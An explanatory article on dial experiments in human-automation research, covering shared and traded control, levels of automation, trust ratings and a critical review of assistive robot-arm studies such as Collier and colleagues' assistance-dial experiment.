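# Dial experiments on how people hand control to automated systems and AI

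## What a dial experiment is and what it records

A dial experiment is a study in which a person sets or reads a graded control while an automated system does part or all of the work. In one version, a person steers a robot arm towards a water bottle with a joystick in one hand and turns a dial with the other to set how much the robot helps. The arm goes where the joystick points at one end of the dial and follows the robot's own route to the bottle at the other. A monitor shows the current setting as a percentage, and a computer logs it throughout. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) built this set-up for *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* to find out how much assistance people want when they can choose the amount.

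"Dial experiment" is a label for a family of designs with no agreed protocol, and some use a slider, a lever or a plain switch instead of a dial. These studies go back to the 1950s and come from aviation, process control, robotics, game research and, more recently, work on AI agents. They examine how much control people give away, what they want the machine to do, and whether they still feel in charge. What a researcher can learn from a study depends first on what the dial or other control does.

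### What the dial does

The robot-arm dial sets the machine's share of control. The person and the robot both steer the arm toward the bottle, and the dial determines whose route has more influence on the arm's movement.

A dial can also set the machine's goal without changing how work is divided between person and machine. With a thermostat, for example, the householder picks a temperature and the thermostat runs the heating. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), participants supervised a group of autonomous agents searching for survivors, and intervened by changing how widely the group spread out. In another experiment, the dial runs from accuracy to profit, and its setting becomes an AI agent's goal. Turning such a dial all the way to one side changes what the person is asking for, but gives away no more control than leaving it in the middle.

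In dial watching, participants watch a dial instead of turning it. The pointer shows the state of a system that runs by itself, and their job is to notice when the reading goes wrong. Researchers record what participants catch, what they miss and how long they take.

Finally, people can use a dial to report a feeling from moment to moment. In this literature the feeling is often trust, which here means a person's expectation that the automated system will do the task well. Because people can adjust the dial throughout a session, it can record a collapse and recovery in trust that a single questionnaire rating at the end would not show.

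*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes an experiment that used an on-screen slider in place of a dial. Participants commanded a remote robot arm that sorted stowage aboard a simulated International Space Station. The arm's performance varied from trial to trial, depending on which algorithm was running it. The slider sat next to the video of the arm, and participants could move it whenever they liked or not at all, so the timing of a movement can suggest its cause. If someone lowers the slider just after the arm puts a bag in the wrong place, the misplaced bag is a likely reason.

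The researchers never returned the slider to its centre, because a reset would have prompted people to rate their trust even if it hadn't changed. But when someone left the slider untouched for several minutes, it was unclear whether their trust was steady or they had forgotten about the slider. When the researchers asked afterwards what had made people change their ratings, 85% of responses mentioned accuracy or where the stowage ended up, and 15% mentioned the robot's behaviour (a response could mention both). The researchers had not given participants a definition of trust, so this is decent evidence that the ratings reflected something about task performance. A few people used the slider differently, including one who moved it to see whether it would affect the robot and one who was unsure what trust meant.

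Other studies interrupt people to ask for a rating. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), the task paused every 45 seconds and a slider appeared with the statement "I trust this autonomous system", which gave eight readings in a six-minute trial. A sudden loss of trust 10 seconds after one reading could fade in the 35 seconds before the next. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) used both continuous and prompted ratings in one driving simulator. Their 31 participants held a small device with a lever and pressed it harder the more uncomfortable the self-driving car made them, on a scale from 0 to 100 sampled 300 times a second. They also rated their trust from 1 to 10 when prompted on a console after particular events or quiet stretches, ten times in the first drive and seven in the second, while the car kept going. The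 lever has a problem similar to the slider's, since a light press may mean either comfort or distraction.

### Blending two commands

When a dial sets the machine's share of control, the usual arithmetic is a weighted average:

output = α × machine command + (1 − α) × human command

The number α (alpha) is the assistance level. Some papers write λ, γ or φ instead. At α = 0 only the person's command moves the arm, at α = 1 only the machine's does, and at α = 0.5 the two have equal weight.

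For a robot arm, a command is a velocity, which has a direction and a speed. Suppose the person pushes the joystick straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second, and the robot's route runs directly to the right at the same speed. With α at 0.5, the arm moves diagonally, at 45 degrees, and at only about 7 centimetres a second, because the average of these two velocities is slower than either one. With α at 0.25, it moves about 18 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If the two commands have equal speeds and opposite directions, the arm stands still at α = 0.5. The dial affects the arm's movement only to the extent that the commands differ, so a person whose joystick movements already match the robot's route would notice no change at any setting.

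Real systems use additional rules. Collier and colleagues, for example, blended only the direction and took the speed from the joystick, which avoids the slowdown. Even at α = 1, the arm therefore stood still until the person moved the stick, so this setting was not quite full automation in the everyday sense.

### Sharing control and trading it

Blending is a form of shared control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished shared from traded control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They define control as shared when a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, and as traded when they work on the same task at different times. A driver shares control with a car that nudges the steering wheel back towards the lane, and trades control by pressing a button to let the car steer,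 then taking the wheel again at the exit.

A driver can share control of the steering with a car while trading control of the speed. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, give the example of a car with a guiding steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. They also distinguish two kinds of sharing. In haptic shared control, the machine pushes on the same wheel or stick the person is holding, so the person feels any disagreement through their hands. In blending, the computer combines its command with the person's after the person has given theirs, so the person may not notice a disagreement until, for example, a robot arm moves somewhere unexpected.

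Researchers do not use these words consistently, and de Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared control" when the person only monitors. They would reserve the term for tasks that the person and the machine could each do alone under the right conditions. That excludes warning systems and the computers that keep an unstable military aircraft in the air. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) uses the term more broadly. It surveys 55 shared control systems from fields including surgery and video games, and sorts them partly by whether the system combines the person's and the machine's commands or selects one. It lists 42 that combine and 13 that select. One of the 13 is Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which looks like traded control under the 1978 definition. Two papers on "shared control" may therefore describe quite different experiences for the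 person.

The hardware can be ordered by how many values of α it allows. A continuous dial allows any value between 0 and 1. A stepped setting allows only a few, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A two-way switch allows only 0 and 1, so the person and the system trade control instead of sharing it.

Each type of control limits what people can express. Someone who wants a little help with the final approach to the bottle can ask for it with a dial, but a switch offers only full help or none. If they take the help, they are logged as having accepted full automation. A switch does leave little doubt about what the person did, whereas dial readings of 0.47 and 0.52 may differ only because a hand slipped, so the researcher has to decide how large a difference deserves attention. With a stepped control, the researcher decides this in advance, because the steps fix which differences a participant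 can show.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced the best-known scale for how much of a job a machine does. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) gives the modern wording of its ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a narrower selection, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a fixed time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It tells the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

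The ten levels of this scale measure different things, so they are not marks on a single dial. The lower levels concern how many options the person sees, the middle ones concern permission, and the top ones concern how much the person is told. The step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7. Level 5 also does not correspond to α = 0.5, because the assistance level α describes how two simultaneous commands are mixed, while most of the scale describes who decides and who is told afterwards.

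A single ladder also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by splitting a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A cockpit collision warning, for example, might do all of the gathering and most of the analysis but leave the flying to the pilot.

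The robot arm shows why this helps. At every dial setting, the robot has already located the bottle and worked out a straight line to it. Three of the four functions are always fully automated, and the dial changes only the fourth by setting how much of the robot's plan reaches the motors. Someone who sets α to 0.1 gives the machine very little control over the movement but cannot change how much of the planning it does.

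The number of levels is a choice. A paper on aviation automation from MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a rival 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris that has five, from no automation through decision support to full automation. Some specialists doubt that any such scale predicts much about real operators. In an exchange with the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Most dial experiments are constrained artificial tasks, so the objection applies to them too. The levels are still useful for describing what a machine did in a given study.

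### What the researchers record

The most direct measure is the chosen dial position, usually taken as the average α over a trial. This average can mislead. Someone who leaves the dial at 0.5 for a minute has the same average as someone who spends the first half of the minute at 0 and the second half at 1, though the first person shared control throughout and the second handed over the whole job midway. The number and timing of changes therefore matter too. For example, turning the dial just before the gripper closes suggests that the person wanted something particular from that phase of the task.

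Task performance is how well the person and the machine do the job together, measured in whatever way suits the task, such as the length of the arm's path, the points scored, or the number of errors. A short path at α = 0.9 is therefore weak evidence of the person's skill.

Reliance is whether people use automation, follow it and leave it switched on. Studies often record both this behavior and what people say about the automation. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) gave participants in a driving simulator a tablet with YouTube, since people might well watch videos while the car drives, and asked them aloud eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment. A driver who is absorbed in a video is relying on the car, regardless of the trust rating she gives.

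Researchers often collect trust ratings together with ratings of self-confidence, a person's expectation of doing the task well by hand. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants gave both ratings every ten trials. They marked a line between "disagree" and "agree" for the statement "I can trust the automated system", and immediately afterwards for "I am confident in my abilities to perform the task". Each person gave 30 ratings of each kind over 300 trials, during which the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Having both ratings lets a researcher distinguish a loss of trust in the machine from a gain in self-confidence, which may look alike when only one is measured.

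Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an event through one's own action. Collier and colleagues measured it by asking people to agree or disagree with four statements, including "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." They adapted the statements from a virtual-reality study in which two people shared control of one avatar's arm. A questionnaire like this captures a considered judgement. Psychologists also try to measure the feeling itself indirectly, by asking people to estimate the delay between their action and its effect. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they caused the effect.

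### Why a setting is not a trust score

A person who turns the dial up hands more of the movement to the robot, and distrust is one good reason for turning it down. But several other factors also affect the setting, and the log does not separate them. A high α therefore does not necessarily mean high trust.

Whether people hand over control depends partly on the alternative, which is doing the task themselves. Hornbæk and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated crane in which people chose between further automation and carrying on by hand. Their choice depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy the task was to do themselves. An expert crane operator may therefore turn down excellent automation, even though a poor operator might accept a mediocre system.

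People may also set a dial low because they want to do things themselves. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot either manually or with full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but by the end the mean satisfaction score was higher for manual control. A researcher who treated the dial setting as a measure of trust would mistake a preference for manual control for distrust of the robot.

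The dial itself can also affect the readings. It needs a starting position, and moving it takes attention that the person may need for the joystick. The robot-arm dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and Collier and colleagues concede that this may have drawn people towards the middle. A reading of 0.5 could therefore mean that someone decided they wanted an equal partnership, or that they never touched the dial.

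Driving researchers have had the same difficulty with other kinds of behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues note that overload, past experience and uncertainty about what the system can do all affect how drivers interact with a car. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that behaviour often reflects workload or decisions about the task as well as trust. They gave their 13 participants a "distrust button" to press at any time. The button did not control the car, so pressing it could not be a driving decision. However, the instructions invited participants to press it for discomfort as well as for lost confidence, so a press did not show which one a participant felt.

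Ratings have weaknesses of their own, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) is a long review of the many ways researchers have tried to measure trust. But people giving a rating are at least answering a question about trust, and a rating is easy to collect alongside the setting. In the search-and-rescue experiment, which collected both, participants had one control for how widely the agents spread out and a separate way of reporting, in steps of 5%, that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. If 45 seconds went by without a report, the simulation paused until they gave one. With both records, a researcher can see when somebody widens the search but reports no change in trust, and has good reason to read that as a decision about where the survivors might be.

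## Designing a knob that divides control between a person and a robot arm

In 2016, nine years before Collier and colleagues published their robot-arm dial, Jain and Argall's *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy* proposed a similar knob for people with severe motor impairments. A robot arm can help someone who cannot lift a cup, but it is awkward to steer. The gripper moves in three directions and rotates about three axes, but a joystick can control only two or three of these movements at a time, so the user has to switch modes to control the others. People with very little hand movement may have to do all of this with switches around the head, or by sipping and puffing on a tube.

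When a robot arm shares the steering with its user, someone has to decide how much the robot should do. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that too little help leaves the user's workload high, while too much may make the user stop feeling in control. Earlier studies had conflicting findings about how much help users want. Jain and Argall cite You and Hauser, who found that users preferred full automation for complex motions, and a study by Kim and colleagues, which they read as showing that users prefer manual control for grasping. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people wanted assertive help on hard tasks but disagreed about easy ones. Jain and Argall concluded that no fixed rule would suit everyone and that users should set the amount of help themselves.

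### Manual control and satisfaction

The study that favoured manual control is the three-week study that Collier and colleagues cite, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues. The researchers trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm to fetch six household objects, such as a juice bottle and a remote control, from a high shelf and a low one. Most of the ten could not pick up any of the objects without help. They were randomly divided into two groups, and each person practised for one to two hours a week. The manual group steered every movement and rotation of the gripper with on-screen buttons. The automatic group clicked on an object in a video image, and the robot reached for it and grasped it.

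Kim and Behal (2009) report in *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients* that the automatic group was faster and needed far fewer clicks over the three weeks as a whole. But the manual group improved with practice. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) report in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* that the two groups took about equally long by the end, although automatic control still took significantly less effort.

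The researchers measured satisfaction with a questionnaire about the arm's effect on people's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, on a scale from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. The gap is small, both groups were very small, and the 2010 conference report gives no significance test. The manual group scored higher on competence and adaptability but lower on self-esteem. Each person also used only one of the two modes, so nobody could say which they preferred. Jain and Argall's reading of the study therefore goes further than the data. The scores do show that a large reduction in effort did not make people noticeably happier with the robot.

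In exit interviews, users thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but those who had steered by hand said they were pleased to be in charge. People who needed more clicks were much less satisfied in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.9), but only slightly less satisfied in the manual group (−0.3). Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own clumsiness more readily than the machine's. Each correlation is based on only a handful of people, but *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) cites similar evidence that users tended to reject a highly autonomous robot when it made more errors.

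One person may also want different amounts of help on different days. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, participants liked having automatic movement as a backup but did not want it on all the time. One participant preferred manual control for independence but would use the computer when ill or less able to move. A level that was right when a clinic set it could be wrong for this person a few days later, which is a good reason to put the control within the user's reach.

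### The knob and its three alternatives

Jain and Argall consulted two people about the design: an occupational therapist who specialised in assistive technology, and a user with quadriplegia. From these conversations they settled on four interfaces, each of which produces a number between 0 and 1:

- A knob, which raises the number when turned clockwise. It requires some use of the thumb and fingers.
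- A slider, which raises the number as it moves up. The user can push it without moving the thumb or fingers.
- Two buttons, one to raise the number and one to lower it.
- A single button, which raises the number with one press and lowers it with two presses in quick succession.

The knob and slider show the current setting by their position, and the button versions have a bar of lights for the same purpose.

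The choice of interface matters if researchers want to treat the setting as data, because it may affect which setting a user ends up with. With the single button, asking for less help takes twice as many presses as asking for more, and the user has to make them within a time limit. Somebody with a weak or slow hand might leave the setting higher than they would like. The slider and the two-button version make raising and lowering the setting about equally easy. Two consultations were too few to show how much these differences matter across users, and Jain and Argall planned to compare all four interfaces in an experiment.

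### What the knob could govern

The obvious use of the knob is to set the assistance level α, though many shared-control systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident that it has identified what the person is reaching for.

Suppose a mug and a box stand on a table. The robot has a route to each object and continually scores both. An object's score goes up when the person's joystick input matches the route to that object, and when the gripper is near the object and at a suitable angle to grasp it. The robot treats the higher-scoring object as the goal and uses that object's score as its confidence, c. If the person steers away from the mug, the mug's score falls, and the robot's share of control can fall with it.

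Three numbers describe how confidence turns into assistance. Below a minimum confidence, c_min, the robot gives no help. Above a higher threshold, c_max, it gives the most help it may give, α_max. Between the two, assistance rises in a straight line:

α = α_max × (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

For example, with c_min = 0.3, c_max = 0.8 and α_max = 0.6, the person steers alone when the robot's confidence is 0.2. At 0.55, halfway up the slope, α is 0.3. At 0.8 and above, α stays at 0.6.

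Jain and Argall proposed three schemes for connecting the knob to this curve. In the first, the knob sets c_max, which determines how readily the robot takes over as its confidence grows. In the second, it sets α_max, the limit on the robot's help. In the third, it sets α directly, without using the curve. The table shows how each scheme would affect the example.

| What the user does | α at confidence 0.2 | α at confidence 0.55 | α at confidence 0.9 |
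|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the example curve alone | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Lowers c_max from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Raises α_max from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Sets α directly to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first scheme changes when help arrives but not the maximum amount. It would suit somebody who is happy with the robot's help near the mug but wants it earlier. Because the knob sets c_max directly, a clockwise turn raises the confidence that the robot needs, so the person gets less help. In the other two schemes, the same turn gives more help. A finished device would have to reverse one of these directions so that they match.

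The direct scheme differs from the other two mainly when the robot is unsure. With α fixed at 0.6, the robot pulls just as hard towards the box on a poor guess as on a good one, and a person who wants the mug has to fight it or turn the knob down. The confidence curve offers some protection against this, but it makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict, because the help changes during a reach while the knob stays still. Jain and Argall left open which approach users would accept more readily.

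The schemes also differ in what a researcher could learn from the log. A reading of 0.6 means the robot had 60% of the weight under the direct scheme, but under the second scheme it means only that the person would allow the robot up to 60%, and the robot may have contributed nothing for most of the reach. Comparing knob settings between studies therefore requires knowing which scheme each study used.

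Jain and Argall planned to have people with and without motor impairments try the interfaces and schemes on a robot arm. They planned to record completion times, mode switches and how often people adjusted the setting, and to ask which versions people liked. The paper contains no results.

### Asking an operator for more or less help

Results came from the same laboratory's related pilot study, which did not use the knob (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016, *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*). Participants said aloud whether they wanted more or less help, and an operator changed the curve for them.

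Engineers usually choose a machine's setting by writing a cost function, a formula that adds up whatever they want to avoid, such as time and energy. A computer finds the setting with the lowest total. Gopinath and colleagues argue that nobody can write the right formula for an assistive robot, because it would also have to include comfort, independence and satisfaction. They left the formula undefined and had users search for the best setting by trial and error. A user who settled on a slower setting than one they had already tried presumably cared about more than speed.

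Seventeen people took part, 13 without injuries and four with spinal cord injuries. After practising on a coffee carafe, they used a joystick for two tasks, moving the arm into position to grasp one of two objects and moving a spoon into position to scoop from one of two bowls. About half did the scooping task first. Before each task, they tried the arm with no help and then at minimum, middle and maximum levels of help that the researchers had chosen. They then customised the level by asking for a change, trying it on the task, and repeating this until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average and never more than fifteen. After that, the researchers recorded three trials at each of the minimum, maximum and customised levels.

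The operator followed a set of rules, raising α_max by 0.1 and lowering both confidence thresholds by 0.1 when the user asked for "more". Help then began earlier, grew faster and reached a higher limit. Changing several numbers at once made the difference easier to notice. For "little more" and "little less", the operator used steps half that size. If users asked for more help and then immediately for less, or the reverse, the operator halved the step so that the setting would not keep overshooting the level they wanted.

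Under these rules, the change in help does not match the wording of the request very well. On the example curve above, at a confidence of 0.55, "more" raises α from 0.30 to 0.49, but "little more" raises it only to about 0.33. "Less" and "little less" both lower it to 0.25, because the published rule for "less" lowers the maximum but also lowers the confidence at which help begins, and these two changes partly cancel out. The unevenness matters less because participants tried each change and could ask for another. Still, they were adjusting the machine through another person, and someone who stopped asking may have been tired or polite rather than satisfied.

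### How much performance people gave up

All 17 participants arrived at a setting they accepted. Gopinath and colleagues report that these settings always lay between the minimum and maximum levels or matched one of them. They do not publish the values, only how the settings changed from one round of customisation to the next, so we cannot tell whether people typically wanted a little help or a lot.

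The paper counts rounds of customisation, not the people who gave up performance to keep control. There were 34 rounds, two per person. In seven rounds, the customised setting was slower than the maximum level by at least one standard error, a measure of how far an average might be off by chance. In 14 rounds, it required more mode switches. The seven slower rounds must have come from four to seven people.

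Gopinath and colleagues conclude that some users favoured control over performance, but the seven rounds are weak evidence for this. With only three trials at each level, a difference of one standard error can easily arise by chance. If the two levels had been equally fast, the customised one would still have been slower by at least that much in about one round in five, or about seven of the 34.

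The changes between tasks are better evidence. Participants began the second task with the setting they had chosen for the first, and could then adjust it again. On average, the uninjured participants reduced the robot's help and performed worse, while the participants with spinal cord injuries increased the help and got faster. The uninjured group had used the arm for a good while by then, so perhaps they felt able to do more themselves, or found it more interesting to. Either motive would lead them to accept a slower reach. The contrast with the injured group is based on four men, however, so it is weak evidence about people with spinal cord injuries in general.

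Customising also narrowed the gap in speed between the two groups. The injured participants were significantly slower without help and at both the minimum and maximum levels, but not at the customised level (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the groups statistically equivalent at the customised level, which is too strong a claim with only four people in one group. Everyone had also just spent several minutes practising at or near their customised setting.

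In a closing questionnaire, participants rated the usefulness of the assistance at 5.9 out of 7, their own contribution to the task at 5.5, and the system's at 5.1. They evidently wanted help but still thought of the work as largely their own.

Because the settings stayed fixed during each trial, the study could not show whether people want more help at some points in a reach than at others. Someone who wanted to steer freely across the table and have the robot line up the gripper at the end had to choose one curve for both. Gopinath and colleagues suggested physical controls that the user operates as a next step.

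### Levels chosen by the experimenter

When people choose their own level of help, it is hard to tell how that level affects them. Someone who chooses a lot of help may be slow because of it, or may have chosen it because they were already slow. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the levels themselves, as Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) did at the University of Melbourne in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*.

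Their 24 participants moved a handle to make a robot arm in the next room follow a wavy path on a screen for ten seconds at a time. Meanwhile, they tapped a rhythm from memory on a keyboard, and their rhythm errors served as one measure of mental load. Each participant worked at four assistance levels (α = 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8) without knowing which was active. Half went from low assistance to high, and half from high to low. The researchers treated the first round in each pair as a chance to adapt and analysed only the rounds at 0.2 and 0.8.

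At the higher level, the average tracking error fell from 2.2 centimetres to 0.8, and participants trusted the robot more and reported a lower workload. But their tapping was not clearly better, and their pupil movements, another sign of mental effort, did not clearly differ. The study therefore does not establish that the robot's help freed up attention for anything else.

Pan and colleagues did not ask people which level they would choose, and higher trust ratings do not show that people would turn the knob up. The robot already knew the path and followed it very accurately, so people had little reason to distrust it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the higher ratings may reflect comfort with a better result. People have more to object to when a robot has to guess between a mug and a box. The analysis also included only two levels, so it cannot show whether people would have been just as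 content at 0.5.

### Letting users see and edit the settings

Luo, Zolotas and colleagues later combined assigned groups with user choice in an experiment with 12 people (*User-customizable Shared Control for Robot Teleoperation via Virtual Reality*, 2024). Participants played the buzz wire game, in which the player guides a loop along a bent wire without letting the two touch. A robot arm held the loop, and the player steered the arm while wearing a virtual-reality headset.

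Four participants steered without assistance. Another four had shared control that adjusted automatically after each trial according to how well they had kept the loop away from the wire. The last four set the assistance themselves. Between trials they opened a chart with five settings, including speed, help with depth and how readily the loop turned. They changed these in steps of 5 on a scale from 10 to 100, which started at 10 so that nobody could choose full automation. Everyone played five trials in each of four sessions over two weeks, and the final session used a new wire.

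On the new wire, the people who set their own assistance took 25.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.5 for those without assistance and 43.2 for those with automatic adjustment. Across the later sessions, the people who set their own were significantly faster than the automatic group but about as fast as those without assistance. These results suggest that letting users choose worked better than this particular automatic rule, but they give little reason to think that customised assistance made people faster than no assistance.

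The settings people chose are more informative about preference. They varied more from person to person than those the automatic rule produced, which fits Jain and Argall's argument that a single rule will not suit everybody. However, all four people settled on similar values for the turning control, and Luo and colleagues considered that control redundant. One participant misunderstood a setting and performed worse as a result. More controls let people ask for more specific help, but researchers can infer what someone wanted from a setting only if that person knew what it did.

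Luo and colleagues suggest replacing the task-specific settings with a single assistance slider that users could adjust while the robot is moving. This is close to the direct scheme that Jain and Argall had sketched in 2016. Collier and colleagues tested the idea with a dial that people could turn in the middle of a reach.

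## A dial that sets robot assistance during grasping

The dial experiment was first planned to find out which movements people want help with. In *Uncovering People's Preferences for Robot Autonomy in Assistive Teleoperation*, Collier and Admoni predicted that people would turn up the robot's help for the last fine movements towards a difficult object. They also expected people to want more help rotating the gripper than moving it from place to place. In the finished study, Collier and colleagues left out the rotations and gave the sense of agency a much larger role.

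Twenty-four people in Pittsburgh, more than half aged 18 to 24, steered a robot arm with seven joints. Pushing the joystick moved the gripper forwards, backwards or sideways, and twisting it moved the gripper up or down, so participants never had to switch modes. The robot's route ended just in front of the object. When participants were happy with the gripper's position, they pressed a button, and the gripper moved forward about two inches and closed. This last step was automatic at every setting, so the dial affected only the approach.

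The joystick set the arm's speed at every value of α. At α = 1 it set only the speed, so a push in any direction moved the arm along the robot's route, and letting go stopped it. The robot controlled the speed only when the gripper had almost arrived, when it slowed the arm to a halt.

Each session began with a perception test, in which the researchers set α themselves, kept its value hidden and disabled the dial. In the grasping trials that followed, participants could turn the dial whenever they liked. All the agency ratings come from the perception test, and all the chosen settings come from the grasping trials.

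### Levels that participants could not see

In each of the perception test's five rounds, participants grasped a small can of tomato paste twice. The value of α was either the same both times or differed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Participants then said which grasp the robot had helped with more, or that the help was equal.

When the levels differed by 0.1, most people called them equal. When they differed by 0.2 or more, more than half gave the right answer, so the smallest difference people could reliably notice seems to lie between 0.1 and 0.2. The average participant got three of the five rounds right, compared with fewer than two expected from guessing among three answers.

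This threshold is only rough. Each person tried each size of difference once, which gives 24 answers per size, spread over the whole range of α. A step from 0 to 0.2 may be easier or harder to notice than a step from 0.5 to 0.7. How well someone steers also matters, because a person already on the robot's route has little to notice.

After the second grasp in each round, participants rated the four agency statements on a five-point scale. Each participant's second grasps covered five levels of α once each (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so the 24 people gave 120 ratings of each statement. As α rose, participants agreed less that they were controlling the arm, that they were causing its movement, and that it moved as they wanted and as they intended.

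Ratings fell most clearly in the middle of the scale. For all four statements, the ratings at 0 and 0.25 did not differ significantly, and neither did those at 0.75 and 1, but every other pair of levels did. Designers might therefore be able to provide a little help without much reducing people's sense of agency, though 24 people are too few to establish that two levels feel the same, and a larger study might well find a difference between 0 and 0.25.

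The statistical analysis is also flawed, because Collier and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the 120 ratings as if they came from 120 different people. Each person gave five ratings, and someone who rates generously at one level probably does so at the others, so the very small p-values are unreliable. This mistake is unlikely to have created the decline, because everyone tried every level and a generous rater therefore raises all five averages alike. A test that compared each person's ratings with one another would probably have shown the decline more clearly.

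*The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* gives independent support from a cursor task, in which agency ratings rose with every increase in the person's share of control. Slowing the cursor made little difference to the ratings, except when people had full control and the cursor moved at a quarter of the normal speed. If the same is true of robot arms, letting people set the speed with the joystick may have done little to protect their sense of agency once the robot was choosing the direction.

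### Agency and the length of the path

Collier and colleagues measured performance by the length of the gripper's path, counting a shorter path as more efficient. Across the 120 grasps, people reported more agency when the path was longer (r = 0.52), so the researchers concluded that agency and efficiency may trade off. Path length accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the agency ratings.

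The ratings are not independent, which is a more serious problem here because the p-value for the correlation also assumes 120 separate people. An even bigger problem is that α affects both measurements. Raising α lowers the agency ratings and shortens the path, so the two would be correlated even if path length were unrelated to agency at any one level of help. The shortening is also largely built into the machine, since at α = 1 the arm follows a straight line to the object however badly the person steers.

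The correlation therefore adds little to the separate findings that more help lowers agency and straightens the path. A stronger test would compare grasps at the same α to see whether people who took shorter paths felt less in control. They could easily feel more in control, since someone who steers well without help might take a short path and feel a strong sense of agency.

Some grasps at high α combined a nearly straight path with an agency score above 3, the neutral point of the scale. Collier and colleagues take this as a reason to look for a level of help that keeps the path short and still leaves people feeling in control. This seems to me the right design goal only if a neutral score is good enough for someone who uses the arm every day, a question the study did not cover.

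### What people did with the dial

In each grasping trial, participants picked up a thin water bottle, which was fairly easy, or a golf ball from a tee, which needed more exact alignment. The researchers told them that time did not matter and that a grasp succeeded only if the object was inside the gripper the first time it closed. Each person practised with the dial and then completed eight trials, two for each object at each of two distances. There were 192 trials across all participants.

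| Average α during the trial | Share of trials | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| At or near 0.5 | 53.6% | 103 |
| Around 1 | 20.3% | 39 |
| At 0 | 4.7% | 9 |
| Anywhere else | 21.4% | 41 |

In 66.7% of trials, people did not change the setting during the reach. When they did, they nearly always changed it just once. Collier and colleagues calculate that 15.6% of trials included a change large enough to notice, and suggest that some users may prefer a level of help that varies during a task.

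The 15.6% figure for trials with noticeable changes is probably too low. The researchers identified these changes using the standard deviation of α, which measures how much the setting varied during a trial, with a cut-off of 0.1. A change of 0.2 exactly halfway through a trial produces that value, but the same change made earlier or later produces a smaller one. For example, turning the dial from 0.5 to 0.8 a tenth of the way into the reach is a change of 0.3, well above the threshold for noticing, but the standard deviation is only 0.09. The true share is therefore between 15.6% and 33.3%, the share of trials with any change.

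The published results do not show whether the settings differed between the bottle and the golf ball, or whether people turned the dial up or down as they got close. The original prediction about fine movements near difficult objects remains untested.

### The starting position

The large middle group may not reflect what people wanted, because the dial started each trial at 0.5. Collier and colleagues chose the midpoint to avoid pushing people towards either manual control or full assistance, but some participants may have taken it as the researchers' recommendation.

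Collier and colleagues also think that the mental effort of using the dial discouraged many people from adjusting it. People also had little reason to make changes too small to notice. Someone whose ideal setting was 0.6 would probably not feel the difference from 0.5, so a person who left the dial at 0.5 could have preferred a slightly different setting.

People left the setting unchanged in 128 trials. Only 89 trials averaged something other than about 0.5, so at least 39 of the unchanged trials must be among the 103 that averaged near 0.5. The real number could be as many as 103. An unchanged setting doesn't always mean an untouched dial, because participants could turn it before they started moving the arm.

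Researchers could separate preference from default by starting the dial in different places. If people who begin at 0.2 and people who begin at 0.8 both move to the middle, they probably want the middle. If they mostly stay where they began, the starting position explains the result. Researchers could also make people choose a setting before the arm will move, so that no one keeps the default by doing nothing.

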